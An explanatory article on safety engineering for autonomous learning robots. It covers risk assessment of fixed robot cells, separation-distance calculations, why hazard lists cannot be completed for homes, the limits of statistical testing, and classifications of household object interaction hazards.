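# Hazards of learning robots that act autonomously in complex, unstructured environments

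## Robots, hazards and the safety analysis of a fixed robot cell

A learning robot's behaviour comes at least partly from training data or experience, whereas an ordinary industrial robot follows a program that an engineer wrote in full. A robot acts autonomously when it carries out a task without an operator guiding each step. Developers want autonomous learning robots for homes, hospitals, streets and open worksites, where the robots would move among people who know nothing about robotics and handle objects that no engineer had seen. The study of what can go wrong there draws on robotics, machine learning and system safety, the branch of engineering that looks for possible accidents while a machine is being designed.

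Robot safety methods were developed for the fixed industrial robot, an arm bolted in place that repeats programmed motions in a workspace arranged for it. The arm, its tools, fences and sensors make up a robot cell. The methods suit a cell well, and the difficulties with learning robots are easiest to see by comparison. The standards also treat the two kinds of robot separately. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, excludes domestic robots and service robots that deal with the public.

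### Environments, learning, harm and risk

*Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots* (Ertle, 2013), a doctoral thesis on service robots, describes a structured environment as one that somebody has arranged so that the robot can do its job reliably. A home is not arranged for a robot, and Ertle remarks that even a tidy kitchen looks chaotic to one because households organize their things by abstract and personal rules. An unstructured environment is a place that nobody arranged for the robot, and whose objects, people and events nobody can list in advance. The main reason for wanting robots to learn is that a designer cannot supply beforehand all the knowledge they need in such a place.

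Whether a test of a learning robot stays valid depends partly on when the robot learns. In learning before use, developers train the robot, freeze the result and ship it. The customer then gets the same robot that the tester examined, although nobody can be sure what it will do in a room unlike any in its training. In learning during use, the robot keeps changing after delivery. Ertle describes a research robot named Kate, a wheeled base with an arm, that takes drink orders, serves the drinks and clears the table. A user shows Kate how to pour, and each new demonstration can change what the robot does, so an earlier test may no longer apply.

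Harm means injury to a person, or damage to property or the environment. The general machine safety standard, ISO 12100 (ISO, 2010), is narrower and does not cover domestic animals, property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not harm has yet occurred. Ertle adopts the safety engineer Clifton Ericson's account, in which a hazard and an accident are two states of the same thing, and a hazard is an accident that has not happened yet.

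Accidents also happen when every component works as specified, so a hazard is not the same as a fault. For example, a robot arm may follow its program exactly and strike a fitter who has stepped into its path. Inspecting the robot for broken parts would not reveal this hazard.

Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A brochure from BG ETEM, a German accident insurer, also defines it this way. Ertle defines each risk slightly more fully, as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. This definition makes clear that likelihood and severity belong to a particular scenario, which somebody has to identify before anyone can estimate them.

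### The hazard triangle

Ericson breaks every hazard into three parts. The hazard source supplies the harmful energy or substance (Ertle and Ericson call it the hazard element). The initiating mechanism is the event that turns the hazard into an accident. The target is the person or thing that comes to harm. Ericson draws the parts as a triangle because a hazard needs all three. An engineer can therefore remove the hazard by removing any one of them.

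Ertle's example is a factory arm. The source is the kinetic energy of the moving arm, and the target is a worker. The initiating mechanism is the worker crossing the arm's path while the arm is moving fast.

Engineers can remove the source by limiting the arm's speed or force until a blow from it is no longer critical, but many factory jobs need a fast or strong arm. They can instead remove the target by fencing the arm in, which works as long as nobody needs to go inside the fence. Where the job needs both a fast or strong arm and a person near it, the remaining option is to remove the initiating mechanism by detecting the person and slowing or stopping the arm before the two meet.

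Detection requires more of the equipment than the other two measures do. A speed limit keeps the robot's energy too low to hurt anyone, and a fence keeps people out of its reach. Detection lets people get near a robot that moves with enough energy to hurt them, so their safety depends entirely on the sensor, controller and brakes working every time.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a present-day cell of this type. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field around the arm. The arm runs at normal speed while the warning field is clear and stops when a person enters the protective field. Between the edges of the two fields, its speed decreases linearly as the person approaches. When the person is at distance $d$, the arm runs at the fraction $(d-d_0)/(d_1-d_0)$ of its normal speed, where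 $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the distances to the edges of the protective and warning fields. For example, with edges at 2 m and 4 m, the arm would run at half its normal speed when a person is 3 m away.

### The risk assessment, step by step

Engineers choose among such measures using a procedure that ISO 12100 sets out for machines in general. A cell might, for example, have an arm that lifts metal castings from a conveyor into a milling machine while a worker loads the conveyor from the far side.

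The assessor begins by defining the limits of the machine, on which every later step depends. ISO divides these into use limits (what the machine is for and who works with it), space limits (how far it reaches), time limits (how long its parts last) and others. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the limits cover the machine's whole life cycle and the people, surroundings and products connected with it. For the example cell, the limits might be castings of up to 20 kg, trained staff only and an arm with a reach of two metres.

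The next step is hazard identification, a systematic search for reasonably foreseeable hazards. Under ISO's draft revision of the standard, the search covers human contact with the machine at each stage of its life, the states the machine can be in, and unintended behaviour or foreseeable misuse by the operator. It has to go well beyond normal production because, according to Virginia Tech's safety guidance, robot accidents typically happen during programming, maintenance, repair, testing or setup, when people are within the arm's reach. The guidance lists sources of hazards such as a wrong press on the teach pendant (the handheld unit for programming the arm), software faults, radio interference, entry by people who do not know the safeguards, flammable hydraulic oil and poor installation. In the example cell, the hazards would include a blow from the arm, a hand caught between the casting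 and the milling machine, and a dropped casting.

The assessor then estimates the risk of each hazard on the list from its severity and likelihood. Severity is usually easier to estimate. Likelihood depends on how often somebody is within reach, how probable the triggering event is and whether the person could get out of the way. The result may be a probability or a frequency, but Ertle also allows purely qualitative grades, which may be nearly all that is available for a new cell.

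Risk evaluation means deciding whether the estimated risk is low enough. Ertle explains one common rule for this, "as low as reasonably practicable", which divides risks into three bands. Almost nothing could justify a risk in the highest band, and nobody need worry about one in the lowest. A risk in the middle band is tolerable only if reducing it further is impracticable or would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth.

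If the risk is too high, the engineer reduces it by applying measures in a fixed order. Inherently safe design comes first because it removes the hazard. Guards and protective devices come second, and warnings and instructions come last, for whatever risk remains. After each measure, the engineer checks whether it reduced the risk as intended. A manual for Mitsubishi Electric's *Melsec Iq R Series*, a family of industrial controllers, shows this procedure as a flowchart. In the flowchart, if neither design nor guards are sufficient, the engineer can consider specifying the machine's limits again. For example, if 20 kg castings are too dangerous to lift near the worker, the engineer can limit the cell to 5 kg castings. A factory owner can change the job in this way, but the maker of a household robot has little control over what is in the kitchen.

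The last step is validation, which tests whether the finished cell does what the risk assessment relies on. COVR, a European project on the safety of collaborative robots, has written test protocols for this. In COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), the tester lets the arm come to a full stop and then measures its distance from an object standing in for the person. A companion protocol, *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, warns that the risk assessment must come first, because the protocol checks one protective skill against one hazardous situation that the assessment has identified. Validation therefore doesn't test for hazards that the assessment missed.

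### A worked example: the separation distance

A cell that relies on detection needs a figure for how near a person may come before the arm has to begin its stop. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share their space with people, supplies one, the protective separation distance. This is the shortest distance permitted between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, reproduce the formula:

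$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is the distance the person covers between being detected and the arm stopping. $S_r$ is the distance the arm travels during the system's reaction time, before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is the distance it travels while braking. The intrusion distance $C$ allows for how far a hand or foot can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The COVR tester measures only after the arm has stopped, so it compares the result with a shorter sum, $C + Z_d + S_h$, unless the risk assessment specifies another figure.

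If the person and the robot approach at constant speeds $v_h$ and $v_r$, and the robot brakes at a constant deceleration $a$ after a reaction time $T_r$, the first three terms follow from elementary mechanics. The robot takes $T_s = v_r/a$ to stop, so $S_h = v_h(T_r+T_s)$, $S_r = v_rT_r$ and $S_s = v_r^2/2a$. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives illustrative values that belong to no particular cell: a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s, a reaction time of 0.2 s, braking at 2.0 m/s² and 0.33 m for the last three terms together. With these values, the stopping time is 0.5 s.

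| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach, $S_h$ | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) | 1.12 m |
| Robot's travel before braking, $S_r$ | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
| Robot's travel while braking, $S_s$ | 1.0² ÷ (2 × 2.0) | 0.25 m |
| Intrusion and position errors, $C + Z_d + Z_r$ | given | 0.33 m |
| Protective separation distance, $S_p$ | sum | 1.90 m |

The person's own walking accounts for more than half of the distance. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m, because the person and the robot both keep moving during it. The robot's position error adds very little, and *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives it as typically 0.1 mm.

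The walking speed is a convention. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), ISO 13855, the standard for positioning light curtains and similar devices, sets it at 1.6 m/s and sets the speed of a reaching hand at 2.0 m/s. A running person moves faster than the calculation assumes. The assumed speed greatly affects the required distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates only 0.35 m for a small arm that moves at 0.3 m/s, reacts in 0.08 s and stops in 0.15 s, but it assumes that the person approaches at 0.8 m/s. At 1.6 m/s, the same calculation gives 0.53 m.

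The machine's own figures need similar care. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* stresses that, under the standards for safety-related control systems, reaction times must be validated worst-case values that take hardware faults into account, not averages. The worst case can also change during operation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* lists heat, payload, surface condition, wear and dirt on the sensors as factors that alter the inputs. With the values in the table, a person 2.0 m away has 0.10 m to spare. For adverse conditions, the same paper gives a clearance of about minus 0.86 m, so the person should have been about 2.86 m away. A reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 1.2 m/s² would be enough to produce this shortfall.

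### What the analysis takes as known

Factory engineers can handle this sort of drift by measuring again and adding a margin. They know which quantities to measure because so much else in the cell stays the same. Ertle retells an example from von Goldammer and Paul about a robot in a car plant. An onlooker sees a robot surrounded by screws, tools, a storage rack and a chassis. But the fully programmed robot has no environment, because the screws, the chassis and the path from one to the other are all parts of a system that the designer specified. The analysis of a fixed cell depends on that specification in five places.

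1. The task stays the same. The arm moves castings, and anyone who wants it to do something else has to reopen the assessment.

2. The objects are on a list. The assessor knows what each workpiece weighs, what shape it has, how hot it is and where it lies, and so can say what happens if the gripper lets go.

3. Only certain people come in. They are adults with training, they enter by known openings, and the formula can assign them a walking speed. A toddler, or a visitor who finds the robot amusing, is outside the limits of use.

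4. The motions repeat. The program settles the arm's path and top speed, so the stopping distance is a fact that an engineer can look up or measure. For one KUKA arm at full speed and full reach, Himmelsbach and colleagues take a stopping angle of 5.193 degrees from the data sheet and convert it into 72 mm of travel. The base does not move either. A walking robot can approach the light curtain from the inside, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out, and its speed then adds to the person's.

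5. A safe state is always available. A safe state is a condition, usually a stop, into which a machine goes when something is wrong, and an arm bolted to the floor can stop at any point of its path and hold still. A humanoid has to keep its balance while it stops, and the time this takes varies with its gait. For that reason the humanoid study offers its separation distance only as a bound from worst-case measurements, and does not claim it as a certified value.

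## Theoretical arguments: why a complete list of hazards cannot be written in advance

Hazard analysis of a fixed robot cell depends on a specification of its task, objects, people and motions. Nobody can write such a specification for a robot that works in other people's homes. Ertle's thesis collects most of the arguments about what this means for safety, but some of them prove less than he thinks.

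### Surroundings that nobody specified

In von Goldammer and Paul's example, a car-plant robot has no environment because its designer programmed the screws and the chassis into it. Ertle's working definition is that a robot has an environment when it can adapt its internal representation of its surroundings. A vacuum cleaner that maps a flat as it cleans has an environment in this sense, unlike an arm that moves between stored coordinates.

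The difference between a robot cell and a household robot is one of degree. A cell with a laser scanner also responds to something outside its program, the person who walks in. But the engineer decided beforehand that only the person's distance matters, and fixed the response to it. A household robot has to work out which of the things around it matter to the task. Its designer supplies a method for building a picture of the room, so an assessor can examine the method but not the pictures it will produce in thousands of homes.

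Safety engineers ideally want to find and deal with every hazardous situation before a machine goes into service, but developers want autonomy precisely for the situations they did not foresee. Ertle concludes that these aims contradict each other in principle, and that current safety methods are therefore insufficient for autonomous systems. He cites Fox and Das, who studied decision-support software for medicine and thought it impossible to guarantee a complete list of hazards in such a complex setting. Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2011), in *Online hazard analysis for autonomous robots*, likewise judge that the methods inherited from manufacturing are inappropriate for robots in unstructured environments.

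Robot planning has a similar difficulty, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin calls the qualification problem. A planner that tries to allow for every eventuality never finishes its plan, because there is always another one to consider. A human assessor can stop when the time or money runs out, but the list of hazards is then incomplete.

How much this matters depends on what the list has to contain. ISO 12100 requires only reasonably foreseeable hazards to be identified, and an assessor can write a hazard down as a general rule. One of Ertle's rules, never to put anything burnable too close to a potential heat source, covers salad bowls, chopping boards and products not yet invented. A list of situations cannot be completed, but a modest number of rules may cover a great many of them.

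Rules still leave gaps, because someone has to think of the rule first, and the robot then has to recognize that the bowl is burnable and that the black glass surface is a stove. Ertle himself expects a robot's initial safety knowledge to be incomplete. The conflict between autonomy and prior analysis is therefore a good reason to expect the analysis to miss some hazards, but not a reason to skip it.

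### Harm from missing knowledge

Ertle's main example is a robot told to take the dishes to the kitchen sink. The robot looks for a surface near the sink and chooses the flat ceramic stove top. If a burner is still hot and one of the dishes is a plastic bowl, the bowl may give off toxic fumes or start a fire that destroys the home.

The camera, arm and planning software all worked, but the robot lacked the common knowledge that a stove top is a bad place to leave a plastic bowl. Ertle argues that one cannot trace such a hazard to a particular component.

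The usual protection against collisions doesn't prevent this kind of accident either. A weak, light arm that moves slowly and stays well away from people can still put the bowl on the hot plate. In another of Ertle's examples, a robot waters the house plants after a power plug has fallen into one of the pots. Watering that pot could electrocute somebody, even though the same movement is harmless at every other pot.

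Now that Ertle has written about the hazard of stoves, a robot's maker can add a rule about them. Leaving that rule out would be a design fault. But the maker cannot add a rule for another hazard of this type until somebody has thought of it.

The examples show that such accidents are possible, but not how often they would happen. Ertle points out that domestic accidents are numerous and that young children cause many of them while exploring. This is evidence that homes contain many hazards, but it gives no accident rate for robots, which do not explore a kitchen the way a toddler does. Estimating how often a robot would set fire to a bowl requires counts of robots, hours of use and fires.

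### Responsibility for handled objects

The owner of a household object such as a hairdryer or a candle is normally responsible for it, or whoever has borrowed it. Ertle suggests that a robot should become responsible for an object when it starts to handle it. Nobody can sue or punish a robot, so the suggestion is best read as making the robot's maker responsible. The maker's hazard analysis would then have to include everything the robot can pick up.

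The analysis becomes much larger when the robot can pick things up. An arm that is harmless when empty becomes dangerous in some directions of movement when it holds a knife. The robot can also bring whatever it holds near anything else in the house. For example, 200 objects that a robot can lift and 200 that it may bring them near make 40,000 pairs, without accounting for which objects are hot, wet or switched on. The assessor of a factory cell that handles one type of casting has only a few pairs to consider.

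It is harder to say when the responsibility ends. Ertle thinks a knife is a clear case, because the robot has finished with it once the cutlery drawer is closed. A candle full of hot wax is still dangerous after the robot puts it down, and so is a stove the robot has just used. Ertle leaves these cases open. The answer determines how far beyond the end of a task the analysis has to go.

### When stopping is not safe

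A fixed arm can safely stop in any position, but stopping a mobile robot can create a hazard. Ertle gives the example of a department store robot that enters a narrow passage, detects too high a risk of collision and stops, as its designers intended. If the store is on fire and the passage is an escape route, the stopped robot endangers people trying to leave. It would have been safer for the robot to drive on, despite a small risk of bumping into someone.

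In work on autonomous vehicle safety, Wardziński found a related problem with rules that class every action as either safe or unsafe. When two hazards occur together, the rules may class every available action as unsafe, leaving the vehicle stuck in a dangerous place. Following Wardziński, Ertle proposes dynamic risk assessment, in which the robot itself estimates the risks of its present and predicted situations. The robot then stops only when stopping is the least risky option.

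The department store example proves that stopping isn't safe everywhere, but not that a robot should be allowed to overrule its own stop. Stopping requires very little information, whereas comparing the risks of stopping and moving requires the robot to recognize a fire, an escape route and people trying to use it. A robot that wrongly detects an evacuation might drive on into a crowd. Which design is safer depends on how often a stopped robot blocks somebody's escape and how often a moving one misjudges the situation, and the example gives neither frequency.

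### Why testing every case is impossible

Ertle uses the theory of finite state machines to argue against relying on testing to find any hazards that analysis misses. Suppose a tester has a box that takes a 0 or a 1 as input and outputs a 0 or a 1. The box is always in one of 10 states, which the tester cannot see. The current state and the input together determine the output and the next state.

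There are 10 × 2 = 20 combinations of state and input. For each of them, the builder of the box chose one of 2 answers and one of 10 next states, which makes 20 possible choices. With $p$ inputs, $q$ outputs and $s$ states, the number of different machines that could be in the box is

$$N=(qs)^{ps}=20^{20}\approx 1.05\times10^{26}.$$

The tester does not know the starting state either, so there are $Ns$ possibilities to tell apart. This may take up to $(2s-1)(Ns-1)$ inputs, or about $2\times10^{28}$. At a billion inputs a second, the test would take more than 600 billion years. A robot with a camera has vastly more possible inputs than the two assumed here.

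The count exaggerates the difficulty somewhat. Many of the machines differ only in how the states are numbered, and dividing by the 3.6 million possible numberings leaves about $3\times10^{19}$. A maker can also look inside its own product, but this helps less with a learned system than with an ordinary program, because engineers lacked the means to prove a machine-learning design correct, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out.

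A more serious objection is that a safety tester only needs to know how often the machine does something dangerous, and can estimate that from a sample of its behaviour without identifying the machine.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose that a robot fails dangerously at a constant rate of $\lambda$ times an hour. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a fixed, small probability of failure for each input and show that the chance of getting through $n$ hours without a failure is very nearly $e^{-\lambda n}$. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

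$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a robot runs for $n$ hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$ failures an hour. Zhao and colleagues explain that if the true rate were above this bound, the chance of seeing no failures would have been at most 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound.

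Suppose a household robot runs for 1,000 hours without a dangerous failure. The upper bound is 0.003 failures an hour, or one in about 333 hours. If the maker then sells 10,000 robots and each works two hours a day, together they run for 20,000 hours a day. The test has not ruled out 60 dangerous failures a day across those robots. To lower the bound to one failure in a million hours, the maker needs three million hours of testing without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots running day and night would take almost three and a half years to complete those hours.

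The rule also works for miles. American drivers had about $1.09\times10^{-8}$ fatalities per mile in 2013, so testers would have to drive a self-driving car 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, consider a stricter target, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails once in $10^{10}$ hours on average, so testers would wait more than a million years to see a single copy fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

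These figures are valid only if the test conditions resemble those of actual use. A thousand hours in the maker's three test kitchens is weak evidence of how the robot will behave in a kitchen with a gas stove and a dog. The figures also depend on somebody noticing every failure. Butler and Finelli remark that checking whether an output was correct often takes longer than producing it. A tester who sees the robot leave a bowl on the stove may well record a success because the stove is cold.

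Evidence from before the test can reduce the number of hours. Zhao and colleagues let the developers state a prior confidence $\theta$ that the car already meets an engineering goal $\epsilon$, and then assume the least favourable distribution of failure rates that fits this statement. If the test produces no failures, their theorem implies that 95% confidence in a rate below $p$ requires about

$$n=\frac{\ln\left(19(1-\theta)/\theta\right)}{p-\epsilon}$$

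miles. They set the goal at a hundred times safer than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence, the car needs 69 million miles to show that it is as safe as a human driver. With only 10%, it needs 476 million, well above the 275 million of the simple rule.

The saving therefore depends on having good grounds for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple backup system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. It might, for example, bring the car to a safe stop. Such a backup would help a household robot less, because stopping the arm would leave the bowl on the stove.

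Where the requirement is less strict, testing can be enough. For a robot that inspects offshore rigs, Zhao and colleagues consider a target of one failure in 1,000 miles. Supporting this target takes fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles with strong prior confidence, and about 3,000 under the simple rule. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

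A maker can also gather the evidence gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which a maker deploys vehicles in stages. The maker uses the record of safe operation so far to predict how safe the vehicles will be for a limited period ahead, and the predictions improve as the record grows. The scheme limits the risk in the early stages, but the maker is still testing the vehicles on its first customers.

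### What a software update does to the evidence

The $n$ hours in the rule count only for the software version that ran them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that test results supporting a reliability claim come from tests of the version the claim covers. Strictly, an update resets $n$ to zero, and the rule then gives no upper bound.

For example, a maker with 1,000 robots in homes, each working two hours a day, collects about 60,000 hours of operation a month. If it releases new software every month, the best bound it can reach for the current version is 3/60,000, or one dangerous failure in 20,000 hours. Ten years without a dangerous failure would not improve this bound. If every robot learns in its own home, the bound is weaker still, because no two robots run the same version for long and their hours cannot be combined.

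Engineers have tried to keep using the hours logged before an update that repairs a known fault. They fit a trend to the failure rate as repairs accumulate, then extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running. The figures for the six programs range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

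A maker might also argue that the update did not change the safety backup, so the overall failure rate has hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation. A changed learning system makes different mistakes, and the backup may not catch the new ones as well as it caught the old ones.

### Whether such robots have to learn

Learning during use therefore means losing much of the test evidence, so it matters whether robots need to learn during use. Ertle thinks that most future robots will. He argues that nobody can specify in advance everything a robot will meet in a complex environment, so it has to cope with new situations, which "inevitably requires learning capabilities".

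The last step does not follow. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishes what a robot does during a task from the training of its model. During a task, new observations change the robot's estimate of where things are and what it should do next, but the model's parameters (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same. A robot that stopped learning at the factory can therefore clear a table it has never seen, if its training was broad enough.

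Ertle's claim also depends on what autonomy means. He quotes a definition from Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, under which an agent lacks autonomy when it relies on its designers' prior knowledge. By this definition, a robot that never learns cannot be fully autonomous, even if it washes dishes well. But most buyers want clean dishes and don't need this kind of autonomy. Ertle also allows elsewhere that a robot could get new knowledge about hazards through updates, learning or both.

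A weaker claim still holds despite these objections. Homes change and a robot's initial knowledge is incomplete, so if the robot doesn't learn, its maker, its owner or a remote operator has to make up for what it doesn't know, or the robot has to do less.

Freezing the trained system keeps the test evidence valid, but the robot then keeps making the same mistake, in every home that has one, until the maker issues a new version. The maker must also freeze more than the model. Gao and colleagues note that a robot can store records or skills in memory for later use without changing the model's parameters. A robot that remembers where it put the bowls last week may behave differently from the one the maker tested.

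Narrowing what the robot may do shortens the list of hazards. 1X has done this with NEO, its humanoid household robot. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says that NEO can't pick up things that are overly heavy, hot or sharp. This rules out a good deal of kitchen work, which involves hot pans and knives. It also doesn't prevent the hazard in Ertle's stove example, since an empty plastic bowl is light, cold and blunt.

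The owner could instead rearrange the home by locking the stove, giving everything a fixed place and removing loose cables. This would bring back some of the advantages of a factory cell. But the household would have to maintain the arrangement every day, and a visitor could undo it by leaving a hairdryer by the bath. Ertle observes that people want service robots that adapt to the home as it is.

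In remote operation, a person supplies the knowledge that the robot lacks. 1X's product page, *NEO*, describes a scheduled "Expert Mode" in which an employee remotely supervises the robot through chores it does not know. The employee presumably knows about common hazards such as stoves. However, the owner has to let a stranger see into the home. The NESS (2025), a website that comments on science and technology, raises this concern along with the price, which it reports as $499 a month to rent the robot with services included. 1X also has to pay an operator for every hour of supervision, and the robot is not autonomous while the operator is guiding it.

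1X combines these measures with updates. It says that NEO arrives with basic autonomy and becomes more capable over time. In January 2026, 1X announced that the robot was "starting to learn on its own", but the press release describes a new model that the company trained on internet video and robot data (1X, 2026). The Robot Report likewise calls it an AI update. So the new abilities that 1X advertises come through updates, although it is unclear from the announcements whether individual robots also change between them. Other makers may do things differently.

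1X also says the updated robot can handle objects and work in places it has never encountered. If so, customers will soon give it objects that nobody at the company has tested.

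## Classifications of the hazards

Engineers may be able to list every type of dangerous situation that a household robot will meet, but they cannot list every individual situation. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) explains that in hazard analysis, a classification normally supplies the logical types of hazard, and engineers use their knowledge and intuition to identify the actual cases. A classification is therefore useful if it leads engineers to cases they would otherwise have missed, and more useful if hazards of the same type also share a remedy.

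### Five classes from source and initiator

Ertle starts from the hazard triangle, in which every hazard has a source, an initiating mechanism and a target. He assumes that a robot's world consists of robots, humans and objects. Any of these can be the source, the mechanism or the target, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations.

Of the 27 combinations of source, initiator and target, Ertle drops the nine in which a robot is the target, because he counts them as a matter of the robot's own security. Eight of the other 18 involve no robot, for example when a person knocks over a candle and burns the sofa, which leaves ten. Ertle does not separate human targets from object targets, so the ten reduce to five pairs of source and initiator.

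| Source | Set off by a robot | Set off by a human | Set off by an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Robot turns round with a knife in its gripper | User showers the robot with water | Something falls on the robot |
| Human | Robot crossing guard overlooks a car | No robot | No robot |
| Object | Robot leaves the stove on | No robot | No robot |

The five classes cover only harm to things other than the robot. But a household robot is expensive property, and damage to property is harm, so a maker may want to restore the first nine combinations.

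A hazard is robot-originated and robot-initiated when the robot holds the dangerous energy and also releases it, through a fault or a bad decision. Any person nearby is a bystander. An object in the gripper counts as part of the robot, so this class includes a robot that turns round while holding a carving knife. A held drill or electric iron adds its own energy to the robot's.

In a robot-originated and human-caused hazard, the robot works as specified until a person does something to it. In Ertle's example, a user accidentally showers the robot with water while it is cleaning the bathroom. The user may get an electric shock, or the wet robot may malfunction and hit the user. The maker can address this hazard by either making the robot waterproof or forbidding its use in damp rooms. Deliberate misuse also belongs in this class.

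A robot-originated and object-caused hazard has the same structure, except that an object disturbs the robot. For example, something may fall onto the robot, a nearby machine may throw out a part that hits it, or the field of an induction cooker may disrupt its electronics. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review of research on humanoids, describes an experiment on this sort of disturbance, in which Bodmann and colleagues bombarded a small AI chip with neutrons while it ran machine-learned control policies. The neutrons imitated the long-term effect of natural cosmic radiation. The chip's error rate was up to 18 times what international reliability standards allow, and the errors included wrong velocities and positions. Cosmic radiation, fog and icy paths are not objects in the ordinary sense, but the classification includes only robots, humans and objects,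 so an assessor has to classify such conditions as objects or leave them out.

A hazard is human-originated and robot-caused when a person is dangerous, or is in charge of something dangerous, and the robot provides the trigger. Ertle's examples are a robot crossing guard that overlooks an approaching car and tells pedestrians to cross, and a robot prison warder that lets out a dangerous criminal.

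The last class is object-originated and robot-caused. The dangerous energy is in the robot's surroundings, and the robot sets it off, for example by leaving the stove on after using it. By definition, whatever the robot is holding contains no dangerous energy of its own.

The classes differ in what the maker can do about the hazard. Limits on speed and force reduce the robot's energy, so they help only where the robot is the source of the hazard. Where the source is a car or a hot plate, the robot needs some knowledge of cars or hot plates. When Ertle surveyed the research in 2013, most of it treated the robot as the source. The exceptions dealt with robots holding tools. For instance, Haddadin and colleagues investigated what a knife or a screwdriver in a robot's gripper does to the body of a pig.

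### Object interaction hazards

Ertle focused mainly on object interaction hazards, which arise when an object the robot handles interacts with another object nearby. He considered them a new problem that neither research nor the standards had addressed. Two of his three household scenarios are the plastic bowl on the hot stove and the watering can above a fallen power plug. In the third, the robot has to put away a hairdryer left plugged in beside a basin or bath. If the hairdryer slips from the gripper into the water, it may kill someone washing their hands, unless a residual-current breaker cuts the power in time.

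Each of the objects is dangerous only in certain positions or conditions. The bowl is harmless if it is two metres from the hot plate or if the plate is cold. An empty watering can poses no risk of electrocution, and neither does an unplugged hairdryer that falls into the bath. To describe such a hazard, an assessor has to name two objects, the distance between them, and the state each is in.

The state is often hard for a robot to observe. Ertle points out that one could model the polypropylene bowl precisely, since the plastic melts at 130 °C and ignites at 350 °C, and the heat a cooking plate radiates can be calculated. But the robot would have to reliably measure the temperatures, shapes and angles the model needs. He prefers to treat every cooking plate as hot, so that the robot avoids the dangerous place, though it also refuses some harmless ones.

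The scenarios also test the five classes. The stove and the power plug contain the energy that does the harm, so those two hazards are object-originated and robot-caused. Ertle also uses the hairdryer to illustrate this class, but it doesn't fit his definitions. The hairdryer is in the gripper, so it counts as part of the robot, and its mains current counts as the robot's own. The hairdryer therefore belongs in the same class as the carving knife.

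The stove that the robot leaves on is also ambiguous. It counts as part of the robot while the robot is handling it to turn the knob, and as part of the surroundings once the robot lets go. The hazard's class therefore depends on when the robot's responsibility for an object ends, which Ertle does not specify.

The labels matter if they determine who deals with a hazard. Suppose a manufacturer gives robot-originated hazards to its hardware engineers and object-originated ones to the people who write the household rules. The engineers will improve the robot's grip on the hairdryer, but nobody will consider the danger of holding it near a bath. It is safer to consider object interaction separately whenever the robot is holding something, whichever class the hazard falls in.

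### Classifications with other purposes

ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, has the classification most like an ordinary checklist. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that carry people, and physical assistants such as exoskeletons. According to Dogramadzi and colleagues, some of whom worked on the standard, its lists contain hazards that these types of robot are likely to share, so that the standard can set a baseline of safety for certifiers to check. The headings include battery charging, the robot's shape, noise, loss of stability, contact with moving parts, and incorrect autonomous decisions.

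A checklist of this sort is easy to use and helps makers avoid overlooking hazards such as the battery. However, most of its headings describe the machine and how it moves. The main exception, "Incorrect autonomous decisions", is so broad that it gives engineers little help in identifying particular decisions. Ertle noted that a 2011 draft already mentioned hazardous objects, but he found nothing about objects that become dangerous in combination.

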